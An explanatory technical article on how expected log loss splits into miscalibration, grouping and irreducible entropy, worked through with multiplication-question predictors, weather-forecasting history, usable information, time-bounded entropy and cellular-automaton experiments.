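# How log loss splits into miscalibration and refinement, and what it pays for extra computation

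## What do log loss, entropy and calibration measure?

A probabilistic prediction states how likely each possible outcome is. A weather service makes one when it gives rain a 70% chance, and a language model makes one when it assigns probabilities to the words that could come next. Such predictions are seldom simply right or wrong, so grading them, or training a machine to make better ones, requires a rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a score. Log loss is the usual rule for training neural networks. It rises when the predicted probabilities don't match how often things happen. Probabilities that match perfectly can still have a high log loss if they leave a lot of uncertainty about each case. Sometimes that uncertainty remains only because the predictor didn't do a calculation that it could have done.

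Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If rain follows a 70% forecast, the loss is −log₂ 0.7 = 0.515 bits. If the day stays dry, the outcome had a probability of 30% and the loss is 1.737 bits. The loss is zero when the actual outcome was given a probability of 1, and each halving of that probability adds one bit. A single probability of zero for something that then happens makes the loss infinite. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) warn in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* that cases where the actual outcome received a low probability can dominate the total.

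Log loss uses a logarithm because probabilities multiply along a sequence, while their logarithms add. A predictor that gives the correct outcome a probability of 0.5 ten times in a row gives the whole sequence a probability of 1/1024, for a total loss of ten bits. This suits language models, since a text is a long run of predictions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the procedure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". This loss is measured in nats, each worth about 1.443 bits. Its average over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text is called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should use this average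 to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

### Entropy, divergence and properness

Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7 and a forecaster reports exactly that. The loss is 0.515 bits on 70% of days and 1.737 bits on the other 30%, which averages out at 0.881 bits. This average is the entropy of the event:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An event's entropy is the expected log loss from predicting its true probability. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no event. An event with probability 0.99 has an entropy of only 0.081 bits.

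Now let the forecaster report something else while the true chance stays at 0.7. A report of 0.9 has an expected loss of 1.103 bits, which is 0.222 more than the entropy. A report of 0.5 costs 1 bit, or 0.119 more. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence for short) of the report q from the true probability p:

D(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. In this example, it is nearly twice as large for overshooting by 0.2 as for undershooting by 0.2. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping its two arguments changes its value. For example, D(0.9‖0.5) is 0.531 bits and D(0.5‖0.9) is 0.737 bits. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, show that every scoring rule has its own entropy and divergence. For log loss, these are Shannon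 entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, and the KL divergence.

The expected log loss of a report q is therefore H(p) + D(p‖q). The forecaster can't change H(p), and D(p‖q) is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so reporting the true probability minimises expected loss. A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a lower expected loss than the true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher one.

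Some plausible scoring rules are not strictly proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the prediction and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier, in 1950, with first looking for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. Brier squared the distance, which gives the Brier score, and this rule is strictly proper too. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write that a proper rule encourages forecasters to assess carefully and to be honest.

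Log loss is proper on average, but a bad forecast can still score well on a single case, because the rule uses only the probability given to the outcome that occurred and ignores how the predictor divided the rest. Silva Filho and colleagues consider a case with three possible classes, where one model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and another gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the first class is the true one, the two models score the same. But suppose that the real frequencies are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Over many cases, the second class occurs a fifth of the time, and each time the second model's loss is one bit higher than the first's. The second model's average loss is therefore 0.922 bits, compared with 0.722 for the first.

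### Calibration

The true probability of a given day's rain is not something anyone can look up. What an observer can check is whether a forecaster's numbers hold up over many forecasts. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gives the classic definition: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns 30%, the proportion that occur in the long run is 30%. In symbols, with S for the predictor's output and Y for the answer, a predictor of yes/no events is calibrated if

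P(Y = yes | S = s) = s

for every value s that it outputs. (With three or more outcomes the literature has several definitions of different strength. For yes/no questions, Silva Filho and colleagues note, they coincide.)

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bands by stated probability. Fifteen forecasts gave a probability between 40% and 49%, and it rained on eight of those occasions, or 53%. In most of the other bands, the stated probabilities were also somewhat lower than the observed frequency of rain. Wide bands hide discrepancies by averaging over them, but narrow bands contain too few forecasts to give a reliable frequency.

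Dawid also proved that a coherent Bayesian, someone whose probabilities obey the rules of probability and who updates them on evidence accordingly, *expects* to be well calibrated. The theorem does not guarantee that the forecaster will be well calibrated, and Dawid regarded the result as damaging to the theory of coherence.

Calibration is a weak requirement. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning, regardless of the conditions, is perfectly calibrated. Those forecasts are useless to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella that day.

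### Four predictors of the same answers

Consider a large pool of yes/no questions about multiplication, such as "Is 4,817 × 9,236 greater than 44.3 million?" Half of the questions have the answer yes. The wording of each question fixes its answer, so the answers are not random like coin tosses, and a full calculation can determine any of them.

Rounding the factors gives a clue that takes little computation. Here, 4,800 × 9,200 is 44.16 million, which suggests no, but the exact product is 44,489,812, so the correct answer is yes. If the threshold were 44 million, the same rounding would suggest the right answer. Suppose the clue is right for 80% of the whole pool, and is equally reliable whether it suggests yes or no.

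Four predictors assign probabilities to answers for the questions in this pool. Predictor A ignores the question and always gives 0.5. Predictor B works out the clue and puts 0.8 on the answer it points to. Predictor C uses the same clue but puts 0.95 on that answer. Predictor D finishes the calculation and puts probability 1 on the result.

| Predictor | Probability on its favoured answer | Loss when that answer is right | Loss when it is wrong | Expected loss | Calibrated? |
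|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 (no favourite) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | yes |
| B | 0.8 | 0.322 bits | 2.322 bits | 0.722 bits | yes |
| C | 0.95 | 0.074 bits | 4.322 bits | 0.924 bits | no |
| D | 1 | 0 bits | never happens | 0 bits | yes |

The expected loss for B or C is the weighted average of its values in the two middle columns, with weights 0.8 and 0.2. This gives 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits for B and 0.8 × 0.074 + 0.2 × 4.322 = 0.924 bits for C.

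Two more quantities describe what the clue is worth. The *conditional entropy* H(Y|Z) is the entropy of the answer Y that remains, on average, once some other thing Z is known. Before anyone looks at the clue, the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the clue is in, the odds stand at 80 to 20 whichever way it points, so the conditional entropy given the clue is H(0.8) = 0.722 bits. The *mutual information* is the difference between the two:

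I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

For the clue it is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. These definitions include "on average" because a particular piece of evidence can leave a forecaster less sure than before, for instance by moving a probability from 0.9 to 0.6. Uncertainty never goes up when averaged over everything the evidence might have been.

A and B are both calibrated. When A gives 0.5, the answer is yes half the time, and when B gives 0.8, it is yes 80% of the time. B's loss is 0.278 bits lower, which equals the mutual information between the clue and the answer, but a check on calibration alone would not detect this difference.

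Of the four, only C fails such a check, because the answers it gives 95% are right only 80% of the time. It still has a lower loss than A, because using a clue badly can be better than not using it at all. But if C put a little over 0.96 on its favoured answer, its expected loss would exceed 1 bit. Its loss of 0.924 bits comes partly from overconfidence and partly from an unfinished calculation.

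How much the overconfidence counts against C depends on using log loss rather than another proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that all proper rules give the true probability the best expected score, but they can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. If C's figure were raised to 0.99, its expected log loss would be 1.340 bits, well above A's. Its expected Brier score would be 0.196, against 0.25 for A, so C would still be the better predictor under that rule.

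Properness compares the reports that a forecaster with a given amount of knowledge could make, so it does not decide between B and D. The best report for a predictor that has only the clue is 0.8. D does better because it does more computation on the same question. B's 0.8 is in this sense a *hedge*, a calibrated but vague probability given in place of the sharper answer that more computation would produce. The hedge is honest, since B reports exactly what the clue supports, but B's log loss is still 0.722 bits per question higher than D's.

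If B is honest and calibrated, how strongly does training on log loss still push it to become D? This matters for AI safety because some designs for safe AI rely on a predictor that reports its uncertainty and does not search for answers itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, the Scientist AI. Its predictor is meant to give calibrated, non-strategic probabilities, but it can approximate the ideal ones only as closely as its available computation allows.

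## How does expected log loss split into miscalibration and refinement?

Predictor C's loss is 0.924 bits per question. Overconfidence accounts for 0.202 bits, and the other 0.722 bits come from the uncertainty that remains after the rounding clue, where C stops. An identity that holds for every predictor gives this split exactly.

### Deriving the identity

We can group yes/no questions by the probability of yes that a predictor assigns them. Let S be the predicted probability for a group, Y the answer to a question, and F the fraction of questions in the group whose answer is yes, so F = P(Y = yes | S). Papers on the subject usually write C instead of F. A predictor is calibrated if F = S in every group.

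Now look at a single group, in which the predictor always reports s and the answer is yes with frequency f. The average loss in this group is the expected loss of reporting s when the true probability is f, which is H(f) + D(f‖s). The loss over all cases is the average over the groups, weighted by how common each group is. Averaging H(f) gives the conditional entropy H(Y|S). Averaging D(f‖s) gives E[D(F‖S)], where E stands for the average. Therefore

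expected log loss = E[D(F‖S)] + H(Y|S)

E[D(F‖S)] is the *miscalibration term*, which is zero if the predictor is calibrated and positive otherwise. H(Y|S) is the *refinement term*, the average entropy left in the answer for someone who knows the predictor's output and how often each answer occurs given that output. Lower is better for both terms.

Predictor C has two groups. When the clue points to yes, C reports 0.95, and the answer is yes in 80% of those cases. The divergence is

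D(0.8‖0.95) = 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.05) = −0.198 + 0.400 = 0.202 bits

When the clue points to no, C reports 0.05 and the answer is yes in 20% of cases, which gives the same divergence. In both groups the answer has an entropy of H(0.8) = 0.722 bits.

The derivation uses only the fact that the expected log loss of a report is an entropy plus a divergence. Expected loss has this form under every proper scoring rule, so each rule has its own version of the split. Bröcker (2008) derives the general version in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, for questions with any finite number of possible answers.

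### Grouping and irreducible entropy

The refinement term can be large because the answer is uncertain even given the whole input, or because the predictor gives the same output to inputs whose true probabilities differ.

Let X be the whole input and Q the true probability of yes given X. The predictor computes S from X, so anyone who knows X learns nothing more about the answer from S. It follows that

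H(Y|S) = I(Y;X|S) + H(Y|X)

H(Y|X) is the *irreducible entropy*. I(Y;X|S), the *grouping term*, is the information the input adds about the answer once the output is known. Kull and Flach (2015) call it grouping loss in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*. The grouping term equals E[D(Q‖F)], the average divergence between the true probability for each input and the frequency in its group. It is zero only if all the inputs in each group have the same true probability.

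Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, write the complete identity for log loss as

expected log loss = E[D(F‖S)] + I(Y;X|S) + H(Y|X)

For the four predictors of multiplication answers, in bits, it gives:

| Predictor | Miscalibration | Grouping | Irreducible | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
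| B (clue, 0.8) | 0 | 0.722 | 0 | 0.722 |
| C (clue, 0.95) | 0.202 | 0.722 | 0 | 0.924 |
| D (full calculation) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wording of each question determines its answer, so the irreducible entropy is zero and the refinement term consists entirely of grouping loss. B assigns 0.8 to a large set of questions, each with a true probability of either 1 or 0.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two equally common types of input, neither of which fully determines the answer. The answer is yes with probability 0.9 for one type and 0.1 for the other, and the predictor always reports 0.5. The answer is yes half the time overall, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated, and its log loss is 1 bit. A predictor that distinguished the two types and reported their true probabilities would have a loss of H(0.9) = 0.469 bits, which is irreducible. The other 0.531 bits, D(0.9‖0.5),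 are grouping loss. The proportions depend on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the constant forecast has a loss of 0.25, of which 0.16 is grouping loss and 0.09 is irreducible, so grouping makes up 64% of the loss instead of 53%.

All three terms are positive in a data set that Kull and Flach use, which has eight cases with two features each. Given both features, the true probability of a positive outcome is 1 for the first two cases and 0.5 for the other six. A model that reads only one feature gives 0.9 to the first four cases, of which three are positive, and 0.3 to the last four, of which two are positive. Its average loss is 1.035 bits. Changing its outputs to the actual frequencies, 0.75 and 0.5, would reduce the loss by 0.129 bits. Using the second feature to separate the first two cases from the next two would reduce it by another 0.156 bits. The remaining 0.750 bits would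 be there for any model that had only these features.

### The chain rule

The same reasoning works for any series of information levels Z₀, Z₁, …, Zₙ in which each level includes everything in the one before. For a predictor that uses only Z₀, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado obtain

expected log loss = E[D(Q₀‖S)] + I(Y;Z₁|Z₀) + I(Y;Z₂|Z₁) + … + H(Y|Zₙ)

where Q₀ is the true probability of yes given Z₀. Each information term is the amount by which the lowest achievable loss falls when a predictor moves up one level. For predictor A, let Z₀ be no information at all, Z₁ the rounding clue and Z₂ the whole question. A's loss of 1 bit is then 0 for miscalibration, 0.278 for ignoring the clue, 0.722 for not going on from the clue to the full answer, and 0 for irreducible entropy.

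The chain can also extend to information outside the input X. For example, a patient's records may leave a diagnosis uncertain when a further blood test would settle it. H(Y|X) then splits into the information the test would add and any uncertainty left after it. H(Y|X) is therefore "irreducible" only for a predictor that has nothing beyond X.

### What relabelling can repair

One way to improve a predictor is to leave it as it is and change its outputs afterwards by a fixed rule, such as "wherever it gives 0.95, report 0.8 instead". A rule of this kind looks only at the prediction and never at the input. This is *post-processing*, and recalibration is post-processing that aims to make the outputs match the frequencies. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove that the refinement term is the lowest expected loss that any such rule g can reach:

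H(Y|S) = minimum over all g of the expected log loss of g(S)

A rule that relabels the predictor's outputs must give the same number to every case with the same output. If the answer is yes with frequency f in such a group of cases, the best number to give is f, because log loss is proper, and the expected loss is then H(f). The average of H(f) over the groups is H(Y|S). The miscalibration term is therefore the difference between the predictor's loss and its loss after the best relabelling.

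Relabelling therefore can't improve a calibrated predictor. It also can't lower any predictor's refinement term, because every relabelling of g(S) is also a relabelling of S, so relabelling first adds no new options. The refinement term stays the same if the rule keeps different outputs different, but it can rise if the rule merges them. For example, changing B's outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 gives predictor A, which is still calibrated but has a refinement term of 1 bit instead of 0.722. Relabelling can turn C into B, but it can't turn either of them into D.

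Charpentier and Fernandes Machado used the Brier score to check this on artificial data for which they knew the true probabilities. Recalibrating each of three predictors brought its miscalibration term close to zero and left its grouping term essentially unchanged. A model with access to a second input variable had a much smaller grouping term.

The theorem assumes that the true frequencies are known. With limited data, a recalibration rule can fit noise and make predictions worse. The same authors tested recalibration on German credit records. It lowered the log loss of a logistic regression by about a quarter but raised that of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) by about a fifth.

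A predictor with a higher loss can be more useful once its outputs are relabelled. For example, a predictor might perfectly distinguish the two types of input with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but report 0.1 for the first type and 0.9 for the second. Its expected loss is 3.005 bits, about three times that of the constant forecast of 0.5. But 2.536 of those bits are miscalibration, and swapping the two labels removes them, leaving 0.469 bits. No relabelling can reduce the constant forecast's loss below 1 bit.

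Loss can also fall while calibration gets worse. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe two calibrated forecasts that each give an event a probability of either 0.25 or 0.75, with all four combinations equally common. The event never happens when both give 0.25, always happens when both give 0.75, and happens half the time when they disagree. Each forecast alone has a loss of 0.811 bits, all of it refinement. Their average is miscalibrated, since it gives 0.25 to events that never happen and 0.75 to events that always do. But its loss is only 0.708 bits, with 0.208 from miscalibration and 0.500 from refinement. Averaging combines information from both forecasts, which reduces the refinement term by more than it increases miscalibration.

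### When outputs carry hidden information

The theorem allows any rule g, however complicated. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982), a review of ways to break down the Brier score, gives a deliberately absurd example of what this permits. A stock analyst gives even tenths (0.2, 0.4 and so on) on days when the Dow Jones average rises and odd tenths on all other days. These numbers are worthless as probabilities, but the refinement term is zero because anyone who knew the code could read off the outcome.

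Something similar could happen by accident. Suppose B added a different tiny amount to its output for each question, so that no two questions shared an output. Its loss would stay at about 0.722 bits, but each group would contain a single question, so the frequency in each group would be either 0 or 1. Under the identity, all 0.722 bits would then be miscalibration. Finding the best relabelling would require having a list of the right answers or doing the multiplication that B had not done.

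Neural network outputs run to many decimal places and seldom repeat exactly, so the division between miscalibration and grouping is only informative if g is a simple rule, such as one that never reverses the order of two outputs. Berta and colleagues therefore search a small family of rules when they estimate the terms.

The same issue explains the claim in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (Masnadi-Shirazi, 2013) that refinement depends only on the data, not on how good the forecaster is. Masnadi-Shirazi requires a forecaster to give different outputs for different inputs, which makes the grouping term zero. The claim therefore does not apply to predictors such as A and B, which give the same output to many different questions.

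### From weather forecasts to log loss

Meteorologists worked out the split first, for the Brier score. According to Yates, Sanders was apparently the first to publish one, in 1963. He considered forecasts made in fixed steps, such as tenths, and grouped those with the same value. If f is the frequency of the event in a group, the Brier score's refinement term is the average of f(1 − f) over the groups, and its miscalibration term is the average squared gap between the forecast and f.

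Murphy took the next step in 1973 by comparing the groups with the overall frequency of the event. This gave three terms, which meteorologists still use: uncertainty, minus resolution, plus reliability. For log loss they are

expected log loss = H(Y) − I(Y;S) + E[D(F‖S)]

Uncertainty, H(Y), is the entropy of the answer before anyone sees a forecast. Resolution, I(Y;S), is the information the forecast contains about the answer. Reliability is the miscalibration term, so a lower value is better, despite the name. The refinement term H(Y|S) equals uncertainty minus resolution, H(Y) − I(Y;S), so the three-term form reduces to the two-term identity. For predictor C, the three-term form gives 1 − 0.278 + 0.202 = 0.924 bits.

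Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that reliability and resolution are differences between the scores of three forecasts, and uncertainty is the score of one of them. For predictor C, the original forecast has a loss of 0.924 bits, the recalibrated one 0.722, and a constant forecast of the overall frequency 1 bit. Reliability is the first loss minus the second, resolution is the third minus the second, and uncertainty is the third.

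Murphy's form is useful for comparing forecasters who face questions of different difficulty. Yates imagines two diagnosticians, the second of whom is more skilful despite having a worse Brier score (0.23 against 0.13). Only 10% of the first diagnostician's patients have the disease, so the uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the score is 0.04 worse than that of a constant forecast of 10%. Among the second diagnostician's patients, 45% have the disease, so the uncertainty is 0.2475, and the score is 0.0175 better than that of a constant forecast of 45%.

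In the early 1980s, DeGroot and Fienberg extended the split from the Brier score to every proper scoring rule for yes/no events and introduced the word "refinement". Masnadi-Shirazi retells their example of two calibrated weather forecasters, who match predictors A and D. One always gives a 50% chance of rain, and the other gives only 0% or 100% and is always right.

DeGroot and Fienberg also defined when one forecaster knows at least as much as another. One forecast is *sufficient* for a second if someone who had only the first could reproduce the second's statistical record by adding random noise. D is sufficient for B because reversing D's answer at random in 20% of cases, and giving the result a probability of 0.8, produces forecasts that are right exactly as often as B's.

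Bröcker extended the split to questions with more than two answers. He also proved that if one forecast is sufficient for another, it has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper scoring rule. If neither is sufficient for the other, their ranking may depend on the rule. He came close to the theorem of Berta and colleagues by showing that the recalibrated forecast has the best expected score of any forecast derived from the original. Berta and colleagues state each term directly as a loss, or a difference between losses, obtainable by relabelling. This makes the terms easier to estimate and extends refinement to things that are not probabilities, such as the values in a hidden layer of a neural network.

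Bröcker had already included log loss among his examples, under the name "ignorance". Weijs and colleagues (2010) treated it separately in *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition*. They interpreted the score as the KL divergence between the observation and the forecast, and its three parts as the information-theoretic counterparts of Murphy's. They hoped a familiar decomposition would help meteorologists accept the logarithmic score.

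None of these versions separated the loss of the best possible model from the loss due to grouping. Kull and Flach did this in 2015 by dividing refinement into irreducible loss and grouping loss. They also separated out the part of miscalibration that arises when a model's average output differs from the overall frequency of the event. Removing that part requires only the overall frequency, not a set of cases with known answers.

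### Resolution, sharpness and refinement

The terminology is inconsistent. Sanders called his version of H(Y|S) "resolution", and Murphy then gave the same name to the quantity that he subtracted. Yates wrote "Sanders resolution" and "Murphy resolution" to keep them apart. Bröcker notes that "sharpness" is another name for Murphy's resolution, and Berta and colleagues use it that way. But a forecast-verification guide by CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, uses "sharpness" for the tendency to give extreme probabilities. DeGroot and Fienberg used "refinement" for something of which more is better, whereas the refinement term is a loss, so lower is better.

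| Word | Used by | Meaning, in terms of log loss | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Sanders | H(Y\|S) | lower |
| Resolution | Murphy, Bröcker | I(Y;S) | higher |
| Sharpness | Berta and colleagues | I(Y;S) | higher |
| Sharpness | CAWCR | how close the outputs are to 0 or 1 | depends on calibration |
| Refinement | DeGroot and Fienberg | −H(Y\|S) | higher |
| Refinement error or loss | Berta and colleagues, Kull and Flach | H(Y\|S) | lower |

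Sharpness in CAWCR's sense is a property of the forecasts alone, so it can be measured without knowing any outcomes. A sharp forecast can therefore be uninformative. For example, a predictor could toss a coin for each multiplication question and give yes a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 depending on the result. Its outputs would be very sharp but would contain no information about the answers. Its refinement term would be 1 bit, the same as for predictor A, and miscalibration would add 2.329 bits. Predictor C is a milder case. If its probabilities were correct, the remaining entropy would be H(0.95) = 0.286 bits, but it is actually 0.722 bits, the same as for the less sharp B.

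For a calibrated predictor, the two kinds of sharpness are equal, because the outputs match the outcome frequencies and so imply the same entropy that remains. This is why statisticians often advise forecasters to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, points out that this advice applies only to perfectly calibrated forecasts. Real forecasters may have to accept some miscalibration in return for more information, as with the two averaged forecasts. He proposes aiming for both high resolution and low miscalibration, which also applies to imperfect forecasts.

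Pohle also used the decomposition, with squared error as the loss, to study predictions of inflation and economic growth from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The predictions showed no sign of miscalibration, but they were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one. He traced this drop in accuracy to a loss of resolution.

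## When is unresolved entropy due to missing computation rather than missing facts?

Predictor B gives a probability of 0.8 and has an average log loss of 0.722 bits per question, although each question determines its answer. B has all the facts it needs but hasn't finished the calculation.

Now imagine a predictor that never receives the question. Someone else rounds the factors and passes on only the answer that the result suggests. This predictor would make the same forecasts of 0.8 and also lose 0.722 bits per question. Unlike the first predictor, it couldn't lower its loss with more computation, because it lacks the necessary facts, the factors themselves.

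Shannon's information theory, which supplies entropy and mutual information, gives no credit for calculation. Let M be the exact product of the two factors. M is a function of the question X, so once X is known, M adds nothing:

I(Y;M|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,M) = 0 − 0 = 0

By the *data processing inequality*, no function t of the input X carries more information about Y than X does, so I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Yet if someone wrote the product next to each question, a predictor that could only round and compare numbers would cut its loss from 0.722 bits to zero. These are consistent because H(Y|X) is the lowest loss any predictor could reach from X, however long it took.

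### Entropy for a limited class of predictors

One repair is to say which predictors count. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a permitted class V, such as all linear models or all networks of a certain size. They define

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest expected log loss of any predictor in V that receives X

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. The difference between them is the *predictive V-information*:

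I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The definition's one technical condition is that if some predictor in V can output a given probability, V must also contain a predictor that outputs it whatever the input. Predictors can then ignore an input that doesn't help them, so V-information is never negative on average. *Pointwise* V-information, the version for a single case, can be negative, which according to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) indicates that the model does better by ignoring the input.

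If V contains every possible function, these quantities equal Shannon's. For the multiplication questions, suppose V contains only predictors that can round and compare, and that none of them can do better than using the rounding clue. Then H_V(Y) is 1 bit, H_V(Y|X) is 0.722 bits and the V-information is 0.278 bits. Writing the product next to the question lowers the conditional entropy to zero and raises the V-information to 1 bit, so in this sense the multiplication creates 0.722 bits of usable information.

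Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, which lets anyone encrypt with a public key but only the holder of a private key easily decrypt. The original and encrypted texts have the same Shannon information about the message's topic. A program for processing ordinary language can extract almost none of that information until the text is decrypted, so decryption increases the V-information.

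V-information also depends on direction, unlike mutual information. Cryptographers rely on *one-way functions*, which are hard to reverse but can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If V contains every polynomial-time function and h is one-way, X provides far more usable information about h(X) than h(X) provides about X.

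The theory's results depend heavily on the choice of V. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that V-entropy limits how long a predictor can run but doesn't account for how long it takes to find that predictor, so the best member of V could be a network that nobody could train.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues limit the running time directly and add the length of the predictor's program to its loss. Let X now be a whole set of questions and Y all their answers. Among the programs that can assign probabilities within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimises

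|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(Y|X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is its expected log loss over the whole set. The two parts of the minimum have separate names:

- H_T(Y|X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(Y|X)] is the *time-bounded entropy*, the unpredictability that remains for an observer with this budget.
- S_T(Y|X) = |P*| is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that such an observer can extract from the data.

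Time-bounded entropy can therefore be higher than the lowest loss achievable in time T. Suppose that a program for exact multiplication is 500 bits longer than one for rounding, and that both run within time T. On 100 questions, exact multiplication would reduce the loss by 72 bits but add 500 bits of program length, so P* is the rounding program. The time-bounded entropy is then 72 bits, even though the time limit allows a loss of zero. From 693 questions upwards, the reduction in loss exceeds 500 bits, so P* is the multiplication program and the time-bounded entropy is zero.

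Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training neural networks. The final loss on new data gives the time-bounded entropy. The area between the loss curve and the final loss gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. A stricter method, training a student network on a teacher network's output, usually gives an estimate several times smaller. In these measurements, the budget T covers training as well as prediction, which addresses their own objection to V-entropy. With a larger budget, they expect epiplexity to rise and time-bounded entropy to fall in most cases.

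### A short seed that passes for a long random string

Shannon entropy and time-bounded entropy can differ greatly. A *pseudorandom generator* is a polynomial-time program that stretches a random k-bit seed into a longer n-bit string. No polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage ε. Equivalently, no polynomial-time predictor can guess the next bit from the preceding bits noticeably better than chance.

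The output contains at most k bits of Shannon entropy, since the seed determines everything. Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time observers is nevertheless more than

n − 2 − nε

If a good pseudorandom generator stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits, a predictor without the seed can do little better than give every bit a probability of 0.5. It will be calibrated, and its log loss will total about a million bits. At most 256 bits of that loss are due to a missing fact, the seed, and the rest to missing computation.

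The proof turns any successful predictor into a test for randomness. If a fast program saves at least t bits on a string, its loss is at most n − t, so it gave that string a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings can receive this much. A truly random string is one of them with probability at most 2^−t. Checking whether the program saves t bits is itself a fast test, so the generator's output must pass it with probability at most 2^−t + ε. Otherwise, the test would distinguish that output from random strings. Adding up these probabilities for t from 1 to n gives at most 1 + nε. Fractions of a bit add at most one more bit, so the average saving is at most 2 + nε bits.

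The generator's output has almost no epiplexity. A very short program that gives every string the same probability achieves a loss of n bits, and a longer program can barely reduce that loss. Applying a generator to random bits therefore creates much apparent randomness but hardly any learnable structure.

All this assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which nobody has proved. A proof would settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether answers that a computer can check quickly can always be found quickly. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, reported on 25 November that the P versus NP problem was still open. Two days earlier, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of a related algebraic conjecture, VP≠VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that researchers have considered VP≠VNP a "warmup"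 for P≠NP since the late 1970s.

### Three rules and three loss curves

Finzi and colleagues also measured how well language models predict the results of simple calculations. They used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules.

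Finzi and colleagues first ran each automaton for 1,000 steps from a random start, so that the input rows would show its typical behaviour. They then trained transformers (the usual architecture for language models) of many sizes, with one to nine layers, to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. Under every rule, the input row determines the final row, so H(Y|X) is zero, but the loss curves differed greatly between rules.

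| Rule | New value of a cell | Loss as training compute grows | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the opposite of its left neighbour | quickly reaches the optimum | low | low |
| 54 | flips if either neighbour is 1 | falls slowly and keeps falling | medium | high |
| 30 | the left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | makes no progress | near the maximum | low |

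Under Rule 15, two steps copy each cell from two places to its left, so 48 steps move the whole row 48 places to the right. A model that learns this shortcut can predict the row exactly, so for questions of this sort, computation lowers log loss immediately.

Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide. A model can learn to recognise more of these patterns and what happens when they meet, so extra computation gradually improves its predictions.

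These models found neither a shortcut nor useful patterns in Rule 30. They could do no better than give each cell a probability of about 0.5, even with more training. The extra computation within their reach did not reduce their log loss.

Which computations are within reach depends heavily on the predictor. Simulating rule 30 for 48 steps takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, far less arithmetic than any of these networks does to answer. An ordinary program could therefore predict the final row perfectly, so the flat curve for rule 30 is not an example of the pseudorandom-generator theorem, which applies to every polynomial-time observer. The likely obstacle for the networks is that the updates must happen in sequence, while they had at most nine layers and had to give the final row without writing out the rows in between.

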